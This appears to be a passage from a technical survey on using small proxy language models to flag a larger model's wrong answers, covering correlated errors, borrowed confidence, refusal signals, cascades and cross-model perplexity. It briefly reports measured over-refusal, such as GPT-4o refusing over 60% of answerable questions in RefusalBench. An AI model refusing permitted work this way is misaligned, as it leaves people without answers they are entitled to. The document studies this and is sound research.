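Multiple-choice tests of real knowledge don't show whether models also agree on questions about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and mark one option as correct. One question was about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist in physics. The other models then answered the questions without seeing which option the writer had marked.

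The models matched the marked option on 54% of the questions they answered, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. In a second version, the writer first produced a textbook-style paragraph about its invention and based the question on that. The answering models never saw the paragraph, but they matched the marked option 86% of the time. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and matched the marked option on about 35% of the first kind and 55% of the second.

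Some of this success comes from how the models write questions. For most of the models, the marked option was the longest in more than half of the paragraph-based questions, so a model that tends to pick long options would benefit. But option length alone could not produce 86%, and the researchers saw similar results when they let the models answer freely, without options. The experiment shows agreement on content that models were asked to invent, which differs somewhat from agreement on errors that arise in ordinary use.

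Claude 3 Opus, the most cautious of the 13 models, answered 44% of the direct questions but 87% of the paragraph-based ones, and the other models answered almost all of the paragraph-based questions. A proxy might therefore refuse a crude invention but accept a detailed one, which is the kind a larger model is more likely to write. Models were better at recognizing fiction when asked outright whether a concept was made up, so asking the proxy whether a concept exists may work better than waiting for it to refuse.

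A small model could still share other models' errors. Mistral 7B did well on the invented questions even before its instruction training, while the older and larger GPT-NeoX 20B did not. The most likely reason is that recent models learn from similar text, although the experiment did not test this.

### More proxies do not remove shared errors

If one proxy shares too many of the larger model's errors, a developer might add several more and count votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what extra votes are worth. The errors of their ten model judges had an average pairwise correlation *r* of 0.21. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes amount to is

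$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

and here it gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. Ten judges therefore cost ten times as much as one but provide roughly the information of three or four.

Adding more votes doesn't correct an error that every model makes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry problem on which all four models in a panel gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ per mole, while the answer key listed 11.44 kJ per gram. All four had followed the usual convention of reporting the value per mole, so a fifth model trained on the same textbooks would probably have given the same answer.

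A cheaper kind of checker may also share errors with language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a specialized model that grades work against a list of criteria. The language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and combining the two kinds of judge brought only small gains. The paper does not establish whether the shared errors came from shared training, a common tendency to read criteria literally, or disagreement among the human graders who supplied the correct marks.

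### Errors become harder to detect as the larger model improves

A proxy that works today may do worse when the larger model is replaced, because a better model's remaining errors are less obvious. The most direct evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 15 models both to solve problems and to check one another's solutions. Each checker read a problem and a proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

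As a checker, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so their similarity may account for part of the drop. But it cannot explain the overall pattern, because nearly all the checkers rejected fewer wrong solutions from stronger models, in all three subject areas.

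The researchers traced the difference to the type of mistake. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible errors. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A checker that looks for inconsistencies will find few in such a solution.

Checkers failed differently on hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. In 39% of the cases where a checker rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake of this kind. A weak proxy will therefore wrongly flag more of the larger model's correct answers on hard questions.

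GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B at checking strong models, but only because neither helped much. Filtering out the solutions a checker rejected raised the accuracy of the rest by at most about 10 percentage points. A developer with a strong larger model may therefore lose little by choosing a small checker, but is also unlikely to gain much from a bigger one.

An earlier study, *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. The researchers trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on simple facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Because they controlled the training data, they could tell exactly when a model misstated a fact it had been taught. Larger models made fewer such errors, but detectors did worse at finding those that remained.

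That experiment used detectors adapted from the model under test rather than a smaller proxy. It also measured success by the area under a curve of precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong answers flagged), and precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the detector discriminates equally well. If a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, 89% of its flags are correct when half of all answers are wrong, but only 30% are when 5% are wrong. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases. Part of the decline that Hron and colleagues found may therefore reflect the larger models' lower error rates, which the researchers acknowledge strongly affected their detectors. The rejection rates in *Variation in Verification* avoid this problem because they count only wrong solutions.

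### Where a small model can keep up

Judging a single short claim is much easier than solving a long mathematics problem, and a small model can sometimes do it about as well as a large one. In *OnionEval*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements such as "Tulip flowers are generally black" were wrong. Llama 3.2 3B was correct 90.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 91.5%. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was correct only 50.5% of the time.

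The researchers then put the same facts into a short story. A character called Mike reads in a book that tulips are generally black, disagrees, and says they are generally purple. When asked whether Mike was correct, the 70B model scored 89.1% and the 3B model 0.9%.

A score of 0.9% on yes-or-no questions is too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge, since guessing would give about 50%. In the paper's examples, Mike is always right, so a model that habitually answered "no" would score close to zero. The prompt also told the models to think step by step but reply only "yes" or "no", and any response without a clear answer counted as wrong. The paper reports the 3B model's score on this task as 0.9% in one place and 23.9% in another. The model scored 74.9% with a prompt that let it reason before answering.

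The near-tie on single statements may also be too favorable, because GPT-4 wrote the false statements and some are absurd, such as the claim that aliens invented the Segway. A larger model's real errors are usually more plausible. Sun and colleagues still give a practical reason to extract short claims from a long answer and check each one separately with a small proxy, without the surrounding text.

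### A procedure for choosing the proxy

The choice depends first on which of the model's outputs are accessible. Using token probabilities usually means choosing an open model. If the only available proxy returns just text, the remaining signals are its refusals, its stated confidence and its disagreement with the larger model.

The proxy should come from a different developer and have a different base architecture than the larger model if possible, and it should not have been trained on the larger model's outputs. Many small models are trained partly to imitate a bigger one, a process called distillation, and they may copy its errors along with its abilities. *Variation in Verification* also cites a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues in which checking across model families was particularly effective.

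The proxy's training cutoff matters for questions about recent events. A proxy with a later cutoff than the larger model could catch outdated answers that a proxy with the same cutoff would probably repeat. A proxy with an earlier cutoff would raise false alarms about events covered only in the larger model's training data.

The proxy also has to be competent in the language and subject of the questions, because a proxy that fails on everything cannot separate hard questions from easy ones. A small specialist model can be a better proxy than a general one. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question it used from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13.4% of the time in the main experiment, but 6.2% of the time for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model with 8 billion parameters.

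These criteria can narrow the list of candidates, but only a test on graded answers shows how a candidate's errors overlap with the larger model's. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes, and Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of models separately. To run the test, the developer collects the larger model's answers to questions like those it will face in use, puts the same questions to each candidate, and grades all the answers. For each candidate, the developer counts the questions that both models got right, that only the larger model got wrong, that only the candidate got wrong, and that both got wrong. Among the questions both got wrong, the developer also counts how often the two models gave the same wrong answer.

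The first four counts give a measure called *error consistency*, which Goel and colleagues use as the basis for their own measure of similarity:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. In the example of 1,000 questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. With independent errors, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is also 0.5 and *k* is 0. With nested errors, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.7 and *k* is 0.4, the highest possible for these accuracies. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so the count of identical answers is also needed.

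The best candidate depends on the signal. Suppose that in a pilot of 500 questions the larger model gets 100 wrong, and that two candidates produce these invented results:

| | Candidate A, same family | Candidate B, different family |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, of the larger model's 100 errors | 90 | 75 |
| Same wrong answer as the larger model | 70 | 25 |
| Wrong, of the larger model's 400 right answers | 150 | 180 |
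| AUROC if it refused all its errors | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| AUROC of disagreement | 0.46 | 0.65 |

The same questions are hard for candidate A and the larger model, so candidate A would be the better source of a question-level signal. But it repeats so many of the larger model's wrong answers that its disagreement is worse than a coin toss at identifying them, so candidate B would be better for judging the answers themselves.

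The row on refusals is an upper limit, since a candidate will not detect all of its own errors. The pilot should therefore also record the signal the detector will use, such as refusals or log-probabilities, and calculate that signal's AUROC. A candidate whose errors overlap favorably with the larger model's is still no use if it answers every question with the same confidence.

A pilot can be small as long as it contains enough of the larger model's errors. With 100 wrong answers, the estimated share that a candidate also gets wrong has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, and with 40 it is up to about 15. A very accurate larger model requires more grading, since at an error rate of 5%, finding 100 errors means grading about 2,000 answers. The developer should repeat the pilot whenever a new model replaces the old one.

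## Letting the smaller model answer the question itself

The proxy can provide a question-level signal by answering the question, refusing to answer, or rating its own chance of answering correctly. This takes as little as one call to a small model, which can run before the larger model or alongside it.

### Borrowing the proxy's confidence

The basic form of Shrivastava and colleagues' method takes the probability that the proxy gave its own answer and uses it to score the larger model's answer.

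A variant also asks the larger model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. If $c_L$ is that stated confidence and $c_P$ is the proxy's probability, the combined score is

$$c = (1 - a)\,c_L + a\,c_P$$

where the weight $a$ sets the proxy's share. At $a = 0$ the score is the larger model's stated confidence alone, and at $a = 1$ it is the proxy's probability alone.

The researchers tested the method on up to 250 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice sets: TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA (elementary science), MedQA and eight subjects from MMLU, including law and abstract algebra. Multiple choice suits the method because the proxy's confidence is the probability of the option it picked, which isn't split among different phrasings of the same answer.

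The table gives the averages for GPT-4, with Llama 2 70B as the proxy. AUC is again the average accuracy across all levels of coverage.

| Confidence score | AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by GPT-4 | 80.5% | 0.65 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| Stated, with 0.1% weight on Llama 2 | 83.0% | 0.69 |
| Stated, with 40% weight on Llama 2 | 83.4% | 0.70 |
| Stated, combined over repeated samples | 82.8% | 0.72 |
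| Repeated samples, mixed with Llama 2 | 84.6% | 0.74 |

A random ranking of GPT-4's answers would have an AUC of 73.5%, equal to GPT-4's accuracy, and a perfect ranking would reach about 95%. Replacing GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's probability adds 1.6 points of AUC but barely changes the AUROC. Mixtures of the two scores do better than either alone, and adding Llama 2's probability still helps when GPT-4 has answered each question five times.

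The researchers found the 40% weight by trying values from 0% to 100%, apparently on the same questions they used for scoring, so 83.4% may be slightly too high. The 0.1% weight doesn't require this tuning.

### Why a tiny weight is enough

A weight of 0.1% seems too small to matter, but it is enough to break ties. GPT-4 gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values across all 12 sets. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values. Here are three answers with invented scores:

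| Answer | Stated by larger model | Proxy's probability | Mixed, *a* = 0.001 | Mixed, *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.8999 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.8994 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.8002 | 0.88 |

With the tiny weight, the proxy's confidence affects only the order of A and B, which the larger model rated equally. C stays last even though the proxy's confidence in its own answer to that question is near the maximum. With a weight of 0.4, C moves to the top.

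Llama 2 helped GPT-4 mostly by ranking answers that GPT-4 had rated the same. This tie-breaking alone accounted for 87% of the gain in AUROC from the best mixture. A larger model that states its confidence in finer steps would probably gain less from a proxy.

Stated confidence is still a weak signal in at least one newer model. In *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), Qwen3-32B judged another model's actions. Using a token probability instead of a stated score from 0 to 100 raised its AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets.

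### How much depends on the capability gap

The results for GPT-4 are the most relevant to using a weak proxy, because Llama 2 70B answered only 59% of the questions correctly. Llama 2 70B helped much more with GPT-3.5, but those two models were about equally accurate.

| Larger model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2's probability | AUROC, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
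| Claude-v1.3 | 66% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Llama 2's probabilities predict its own errors with an AUROC of 0.74. For three more accurate models, the AUROC falls to 0.71, 0.67 and 0.66 as accuracy rises. The stronger models' stated confidence is also more useful, so Llama 2's probabilities add less to it. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests a small proxy would do even worse with a much stronger model.

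A weaker proxy also helped less. Llama 2 13B answered 47% of the questions correctly, and mixing its probabilities with GPT-4's stated confidence kept about two thirds of the AUC gain.

### Why confidence transfers at all

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that some questions are hard for both GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model puts most of its probability on one option when a question is easy and spreads it across the options when the question is hard. Llama 2's probabilities can therefore indicate that a question is difficult even when Llama 2 can't answer it. In support, the researchers report a correlation of 0.39 between the questions that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered correctly, compared with 0.19 for GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B.

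If these correlations describe all the questions pooled together, they imply that Llama 2 70B failed on about 73% of the questions GPT-4 got wrong and about 30% of those it got right. For Llama 2 13B, the figures are about 69% and 47%. The 13B model failed on almost as many of the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but also on far more of those GPT-4 got right.

The explanation fails when a question looks easy but isn't. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with about 0.54 for Llama 2's probability. Llama 2 answered 52% of these questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 84%. Most likely, Llama 2 often assigned high probability to a misconception that GPT-4 avoided, which made its probability a poor guide to whether GPT-4 was right. On conceptual physics, Llama 2's probability was the better guide, with an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.52 for GPT-4's stated confidence.

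The smaller model's confidence is also a poor estimate of the probability that the larger model's answer is right. Llama 2's probabilities differed from GPT-4's actual accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 16 for GPT-4's stated confidence and 12 for a mixture of the two. A developer can use the smaller model's score to rank answers, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

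All of these results come from 2023 models and multiple-choice questions. The most similar recent experiment is by Zhao and colleagues, but their proxy reads the larger model's proposed action before scoring it, so the experiment does not show whether a signal based on the question alone still works. The GPT-4 figures are best treated as historical evidence that a smaller model's confidence can help, not as an estimate of how much it would help with current models.

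### Asking a small model to refuse

When a proxy provides only text, the most obvious signal is a refusal to answer. A developer can invite refusals by adding "I don't know" to the options of a multiple-choice question, or by telling the proxy to answer an open question only if it is sure.

Small models rarely choose "I don't know" when it is offered as an option. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Granite 3.3 2B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four sets, first with four options and then with "I don't know" inserted at a random position as a fifth. The models chose "I don't know" in only 32 of 1,600 cases, although 40% of their original answers were wrong.

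The researchers found a better signal in the same two responses. Second Guess counts any difference between the model's first and second answers as a refusal. The table combines the results for all four models. A flagged answer is one the model would have withheld.

| Flag | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "I don't know" | 21 of 644 (3%) | 11 of 956 (1%) | 0.51 |
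| Changed its answer in any way | 322 of 644 (50%) | 149 of 956 (16%) | 0.67 |

About 68% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with the base rate of 40%. The paper's main measure, *composite risk*, adds the share of wrong answers the model gives to the share of right answers it withholds. Second Guess removed 322 wrong answers and withheld 149 right ones, which lowered composite risk by 173 in 1,600, or 10.8 percentage points.

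The alternative that came closest was to show the model its own answer and ask whether it was correct. This lowered composite risk by 7.7 points, but that figure is probably too favorable because the calculation appears to leave out correct answers that the model withheld. On CommonsenseQA, for example, Llama's correct answers fell from 80 to 58 after this check, but its reported risk includes only the 9 answers that were still wrong.

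Composite risk fell most on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it dropped by 21.5 points. However, the signal was less discriminating there than on MMLU-Pro. The models changed 59% of their wrong answers and 41% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.69 on MMLU-Pro. Refusing more often reduces risk on hard questions mainly because most of the answers are wrong to begin with.

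It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the words "I don't know". Inserting a fifth option can change the letters of the others, and small models may switch answers for that reason alone. The study has no control in which the original four options are reshuffled and the question is asked again. If reshuffling worked equally well, the method would be measuring how stable an answer is, and the refusal option would play no special role.

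### From a yes-or-no refusal to a score

A refusal separates questions into two groups without ranking them within either group. Second Guess flagged 29% of the answers, so a reviewer with time to check only 10% would have no basis for choosing among the flagged ones. A reviewer who wanted to catch more than half of the errors could not make the flag more sensitive. In AUROC terms, a refusal gives only one *operating point*, a single combination of errors caught and false alarms.

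To turn refusals into a score, the developer asks the proxy the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and records the share of responses that are refusals. Ten samples allow eleven possible scores, but if the true refusal rate is 30%, an estimate from ten samples will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. The extra calls also reduce the savings from using a small model.

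A developer with access to token probabilities can instead add up the probabilities of openings such as "I don't know" or "Unfortunately" in a single run. This gives a continuous score, but a model can still answer after a cautious opening, as Qwen3-1.7B did in Kazei's experiments. The developer should therefore use sample questions to check how often each opening leads to a full refusal.

Another option is to ask the proxy directly whether it can answer. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked models to reply only "Yes" or "No" to that question. They then computed the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" without letting the model write anything:

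$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{Yes}}$ and $z_{\text{No}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two tokens. Chen and colleagues also computed this probability from the model's internal states at several layers and positions, then averaged the results, giving the most weight to the last layer and the last token. They called this average *internal confidence*.

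They compared both scores with whether each model then answered correctly. The table gives the average AUROC over two sets of factual questions and one of school mathematics.

| Model | P(Yes) | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.67 |

On average, the more elaborate score did not improve results for the smallest model. For Qwen on the mathematics questions, internal confidence took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that required an answer first took between 10 and 181 seconds and did no better. The speed matters most for long answers, because internal confidence takes the same time to compute regardless of answer length.

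### What else can cause a refusal

A small model may refuse a question that it could answer. It might decline a question about drug doses on safety grounds, or one about song lyrics because of copyright. Neither refusal is evidence of whether the larger model's answer is accurate, so the developer should treat these cases as missing data instead of flagging the answer as unreliable.

Asking the proxy why it refused may not be enough to separate these cases. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on questions with supporting passages, many of them altered to make the question unanswerable. The models had to either answer or choose a code for why they could not, such as a contradiction or an ambiguity. They often chose "missing information" when the problem was something else. The best refusal accuracy, which required both a refusal and the right code,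 was 73% on questions with a single passage.

The study concerns flawed documents rather than gaps in a model's knowledge, but it also shows how much refusal depends on a model's threshold for refusing. Models that missed fewer refusals generally made more needless ones. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it refused in more than 60% of those it should have answered. A proxy this cautious would catch most errors but flag so many right answers that its warnings would be of little use.

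Training can move that threshold without adding knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model family, trained on example responses with versions also trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The additional training raised refusal accuracy at every size, by a factor of 3.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Two versions of the same proxy may therefore refuse at very different rates, and updating the proxy can change how many answers it flags even if the larger model stays the same.

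The prompt's wording matters for the same reason. The smaller model is less likely to refuse if the prompt demands a single letter, and more likely to if it lists several reasons to refuse. The developer should settle on the wording before testing the proxy and keep it unchanged in use.

### How well small models rank their own errors

Small models' token probabilities often contain useful signs of uncertainty that the models do not put into words. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) gave 700 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to six open models. For each question, they took the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own answer. A larger judge model from a third family marked the answers right or wrong, and the table shows how well this average separated the two groups.

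| Llama | AUROC | Qwen3 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 1.7B | 0.76 |
| 3B | 0.82 | 4B | 0.78 |
| 8B | 0.86 | 8B | 0.73 |

Even the model with 1 billion parameters ranked its own answers fairly well. The signal improved with size in the Llama family but not in the Qwen3 family, where the largest model had the lowest score.

These scores are higher than those for asking a model in advance whether it can answer. The internal confidence of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.69 on TriviaQA, while the average log-probability of its written answer reached 0.86 here. The question sets and grading differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but a model's uncertainty is probably easier to detect when it has to produce a particular name or date. Writing a short answer takes the proxy little extra computation.

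Asaria and colleagues then trained the models to reply "I'm not sure" to the training questions with the lowest log-probability scores, drawn from a separate set, and to repeat their original answers to the rest. This required no answer key. When these models and others trained to refuse using graded answers responded to a similar share of questions, the researchers detected no difference in error rates, but the study was too small to show that the methods work equally well.

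| Model | Wrong, of answers given, before | Wrong, of answers given, after | Questions answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 16% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 17% | 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76% | 29% | 8% |

The method could turn a model that never refuses into a proxy that does, but its threshold would need adjusting, because a proxy that answers only 8% of questions would flag 92% of the larger model's answers. Someone with access to the log-probabilities can skip the training and use them directly as a score, so teaching the refusal is mainly useful when a later step can read only text.

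The training cannot help detect errors that the model makes with full confidence. Asaria and colleagues report that the model still answered 36% of all questions wrongly but too confidently for the signal to flag. Errors were also concentrated on obscure subjects. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 89% of questions about the least popular quarter of subjects, compared with 32% for the most popular quarter.

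### From the proxy's errors to the larger model's

Second Guess and the doubt study both measure whether small models can detect their own errors. Neither tests whether the same signals can detect a larger model's errors, so using a small model's refusals for this purpose is untested.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Let $A$ be the AUROC of a signal for the proxy's own errors. Let $w$ be the share of the larger model's wrong answers that are on questions the proxy also gets wrong, and let $r$ be the same share for its right answers. Suppose that the signal depends only on whether the proxy is right, and has no further connection with the larger model's success. Its AUROC for the larger model's errors is then

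$$A_L = 0.5 + (w - r)(A - 0.5)$$

The formula multiplies the signal's advantage over guessing by *w* − *r*, which measures how closely the two models' errors overlap. If the errors are independent, *w* equals *r* and none of the advantage transfers. All of it transfers if the proxy fails on every question the larger model gets wrong and on none that it gets right. For Llama 2 70B and GPT-4, *w* − *r* was roughly 0.73 − 0.30, or 0.43. The table applies this value to the signals described above.

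| Signal | AUROC for the proxy's own errors | Estimated AUROC for the larger model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "I don't know" | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Changed its answer | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Log-probability, Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Perfect knowledge of its own errors | 1.00 | 0.72 |

These estimates may be too low, because a proxy's low confidence can reflect the difficulty of a question even when the proxy answers it correctly. For Llama 2 70B, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.60 on GPT-4's errors, while Shrivastava and colleagues measured 0.66. But the overlap between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 may be too high to assume for a proxy with 8 billion parameters. Using the overlap for Llama 2 13B instead lowers the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.66 to 0.58.

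The last row shows that a proxy can't fully make up for a poor overlap between its errors and GPT-4's by getting better at detecting its own. Even a proxy that detected all its own errors would rank a random wrong answer from GPT-4 below a random right one more than a quarter of the time, counting ties as half. The pilot used to choose the proxy can also test this inference with little extra work.

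### Using the signal before the larger model runs

A question-level signal doesn't need the larger model's answer, so it can also help decide which model should answer. In a *cascade*, a small model answers the questions that are easy for it and passes the rest to a larger one. Chen and colleagues tried this on TriviaQA with Phi-3 3.8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using Phi-3's internal confidence to decide when to pass a question on. They could avoid some calls to Llama without losing accuracy. This result shows that the signal helps identify questions the small model should not answer, but not whether it can identify Llama's wrong answers.

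SlimPLM uses the proxy to decide whether the larger model needs to look something up. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Small Models, Big Insights*, designed it for systems that can search a collection of documents before answering. Searching every time is slow, and irrelevant documents can lead the larger model astray. SlimPLM works in four steps:

1. The proxy drafts an answer to the question.
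2. A second small model, a version of Llama 2 7B trained for the task, reads the question and the draft and predicts whether the answer is already known.
3. If not, another trained model turns the question and the claims in the draft into search queries, and the system drops queries about claims that the second model considers known.
4. The larger model answers the question once, with the retrieved documents if there are any.

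The draft is often wrong, but it can still suggest what to search for. For instance, if a draft names the wrong director of a film, it still indicates that the search should be about the film's director.

Tan and colleagues tested SlimPLM with two larger models on samples of 400 questions. For the first three datasets, the table shows the percentage of responses that contained an accepted answer, and for MuSiQue, it shows the percentage of exact matches.

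| Question set | Llama 2 70B: no search | Always search | SlimPLM | Qwen 72B: no search | Always search | SlimPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.0 | 56.0 | 62.3 | 53.8 | 52.8 | 57.8 |
| ASQA | 62.5 | 58.0 | 65.0 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 62.3 |
| TriviaQA | 90.8 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 92.3 |
| MuSiQue | 11.5 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 9.8 |

SlimPLM beat constant searching in seven of the eight comparisons, and it beat answering without a search in all but one. Some of the differences were only a few questions. SlimPLM both decides when to search and improves the search queries, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the proxy's estimate of which questions the larger model could answer without a search.

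In SlimPLM, that judgment depends on the strong assumption that the larger model's knowledge is similar to the proxy's. To train the second model, Tan and colleagues labeled a question as known if the proxy's draft contained enough of the correct answer, so the labels describe the proxy's knowledge. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the proxy also had a good deal of knowledge about the questions the larger model handled well.

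Mistakes in this judgment usually do less harm than mistakes in a detector. If the proxy hasn't learned something that the larger model has, the system runs an unnecessary search, but the larger model can still answer correctly. A detector would flag that correct answer. It is more serious to skip a search because the proxy has learned a fact that the larger model hasn't, but this should be less common when the proxy is much weaker.

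*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) avoids the assumption by collecting labels from the larger model. The method has the larger model answer a sample of questions, groups the questions by the entropy of the model's predictions, and calculates the model's accuracy in each group. A small model then learns to predict that accuracy from the question's text alone, so it can estimate how reliable the larger model will be on a new question without running the larger model. A new larger model would require new labels.

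## Letting the smaller model read the larger model's answer

A proxy that has also read the larger model's answer can react to what that answer says, which a question-level signal cannot do.

### One pass over the question and answer

The proxy can read an answer much faster than it can write one, because it can process all the tokens in a single *forward pass* instead of generating them one at a time. Models split text into tokens differently, so the proxy first splits the answer into its own tokens.

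Gorbett and Jana compute two scores from this pass. *Cross-model perplexity* is high when the proxy assigns low probability to the tokens in the answer:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, $T$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $p$ is the proxy's probability. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, their product is 0.01, the square root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1, or 10. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.6.

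*Cross-model entropy* is the average entropy of the proxy's probabilities at the same positions:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, so the score measures the proxy's general uncertainty at each position rather than the probability it assigns to the token that appears there.

A one-token answer shows the difference most clearly. Suppose the proxy is model A from the question about the Second World War, so it gives 1941 a probability of 0.90 and 1942 a probability of 0.08. The perplexity is 1.1 if the larger model answers 1941 and 12.5 if it answers 1942. The entropy is 0.38 either way, because the proxy computes its probabilities for the year before it reads the year. For a one-token answer, cross-model entropy is therefore a question-level signal. In a longer answer, each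 token affects the probabilities of those after it, so the entropy can depend on what the larger model wrote.

The developer can also ask the proxy whether the answer is correct and measure the probability it assigns to "Yes". This probability is the *verdict*, which researchers call P(True), and computing it also takes one forward pass.

### How well the signals find errors

Gorbett and Jana tested these scores with seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. In each pair, one model (the generator) wrote the answers and another (the verifier) read them. The researchers used up to 2,000 questions each from MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The generators answered the TriviaQA questions once with a supporting passage and once without.

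On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own entropy. The table also includes the other tests and two signals that require more computation. The table covers only pairs in which the verifier's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points above the generator's.

| Signal | Extra work | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
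|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | none | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | verifier reads once | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model entropy | verifier reads once | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model perplexity | verifier reads once | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Answer agreement | verifier writes an answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy | generator writes ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

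For answer agreement, the verifier answers the question itself, and an answer that differs from the generator's counts as a warning. Semantic entropy measures how much ten answers from the generator vary in meaning.

Cross-model perplexity helps most with confident errors that the verifier does not share. When Llama-3-8B read OLMo-3 7B's answers on MMLU, the average perplexity was 154 times as high when only OLMo was wrong as when both models were right. OLMo's own entropy was about the same in both cases.

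The advantage disappeared on trivia without a passage, where the generator's own entropy did slightly better than either cross-model score, although users of closed models often cannot compute that entropy. On mathematics, the cross-model scores were only about 0.04 better than the generator's entropy. A worked solution can have up to 256 tokens, and most of them may be ordinary explanation even when the result is wrong. In a separate run on eight pairs, scoring only the final number lowered the average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62.

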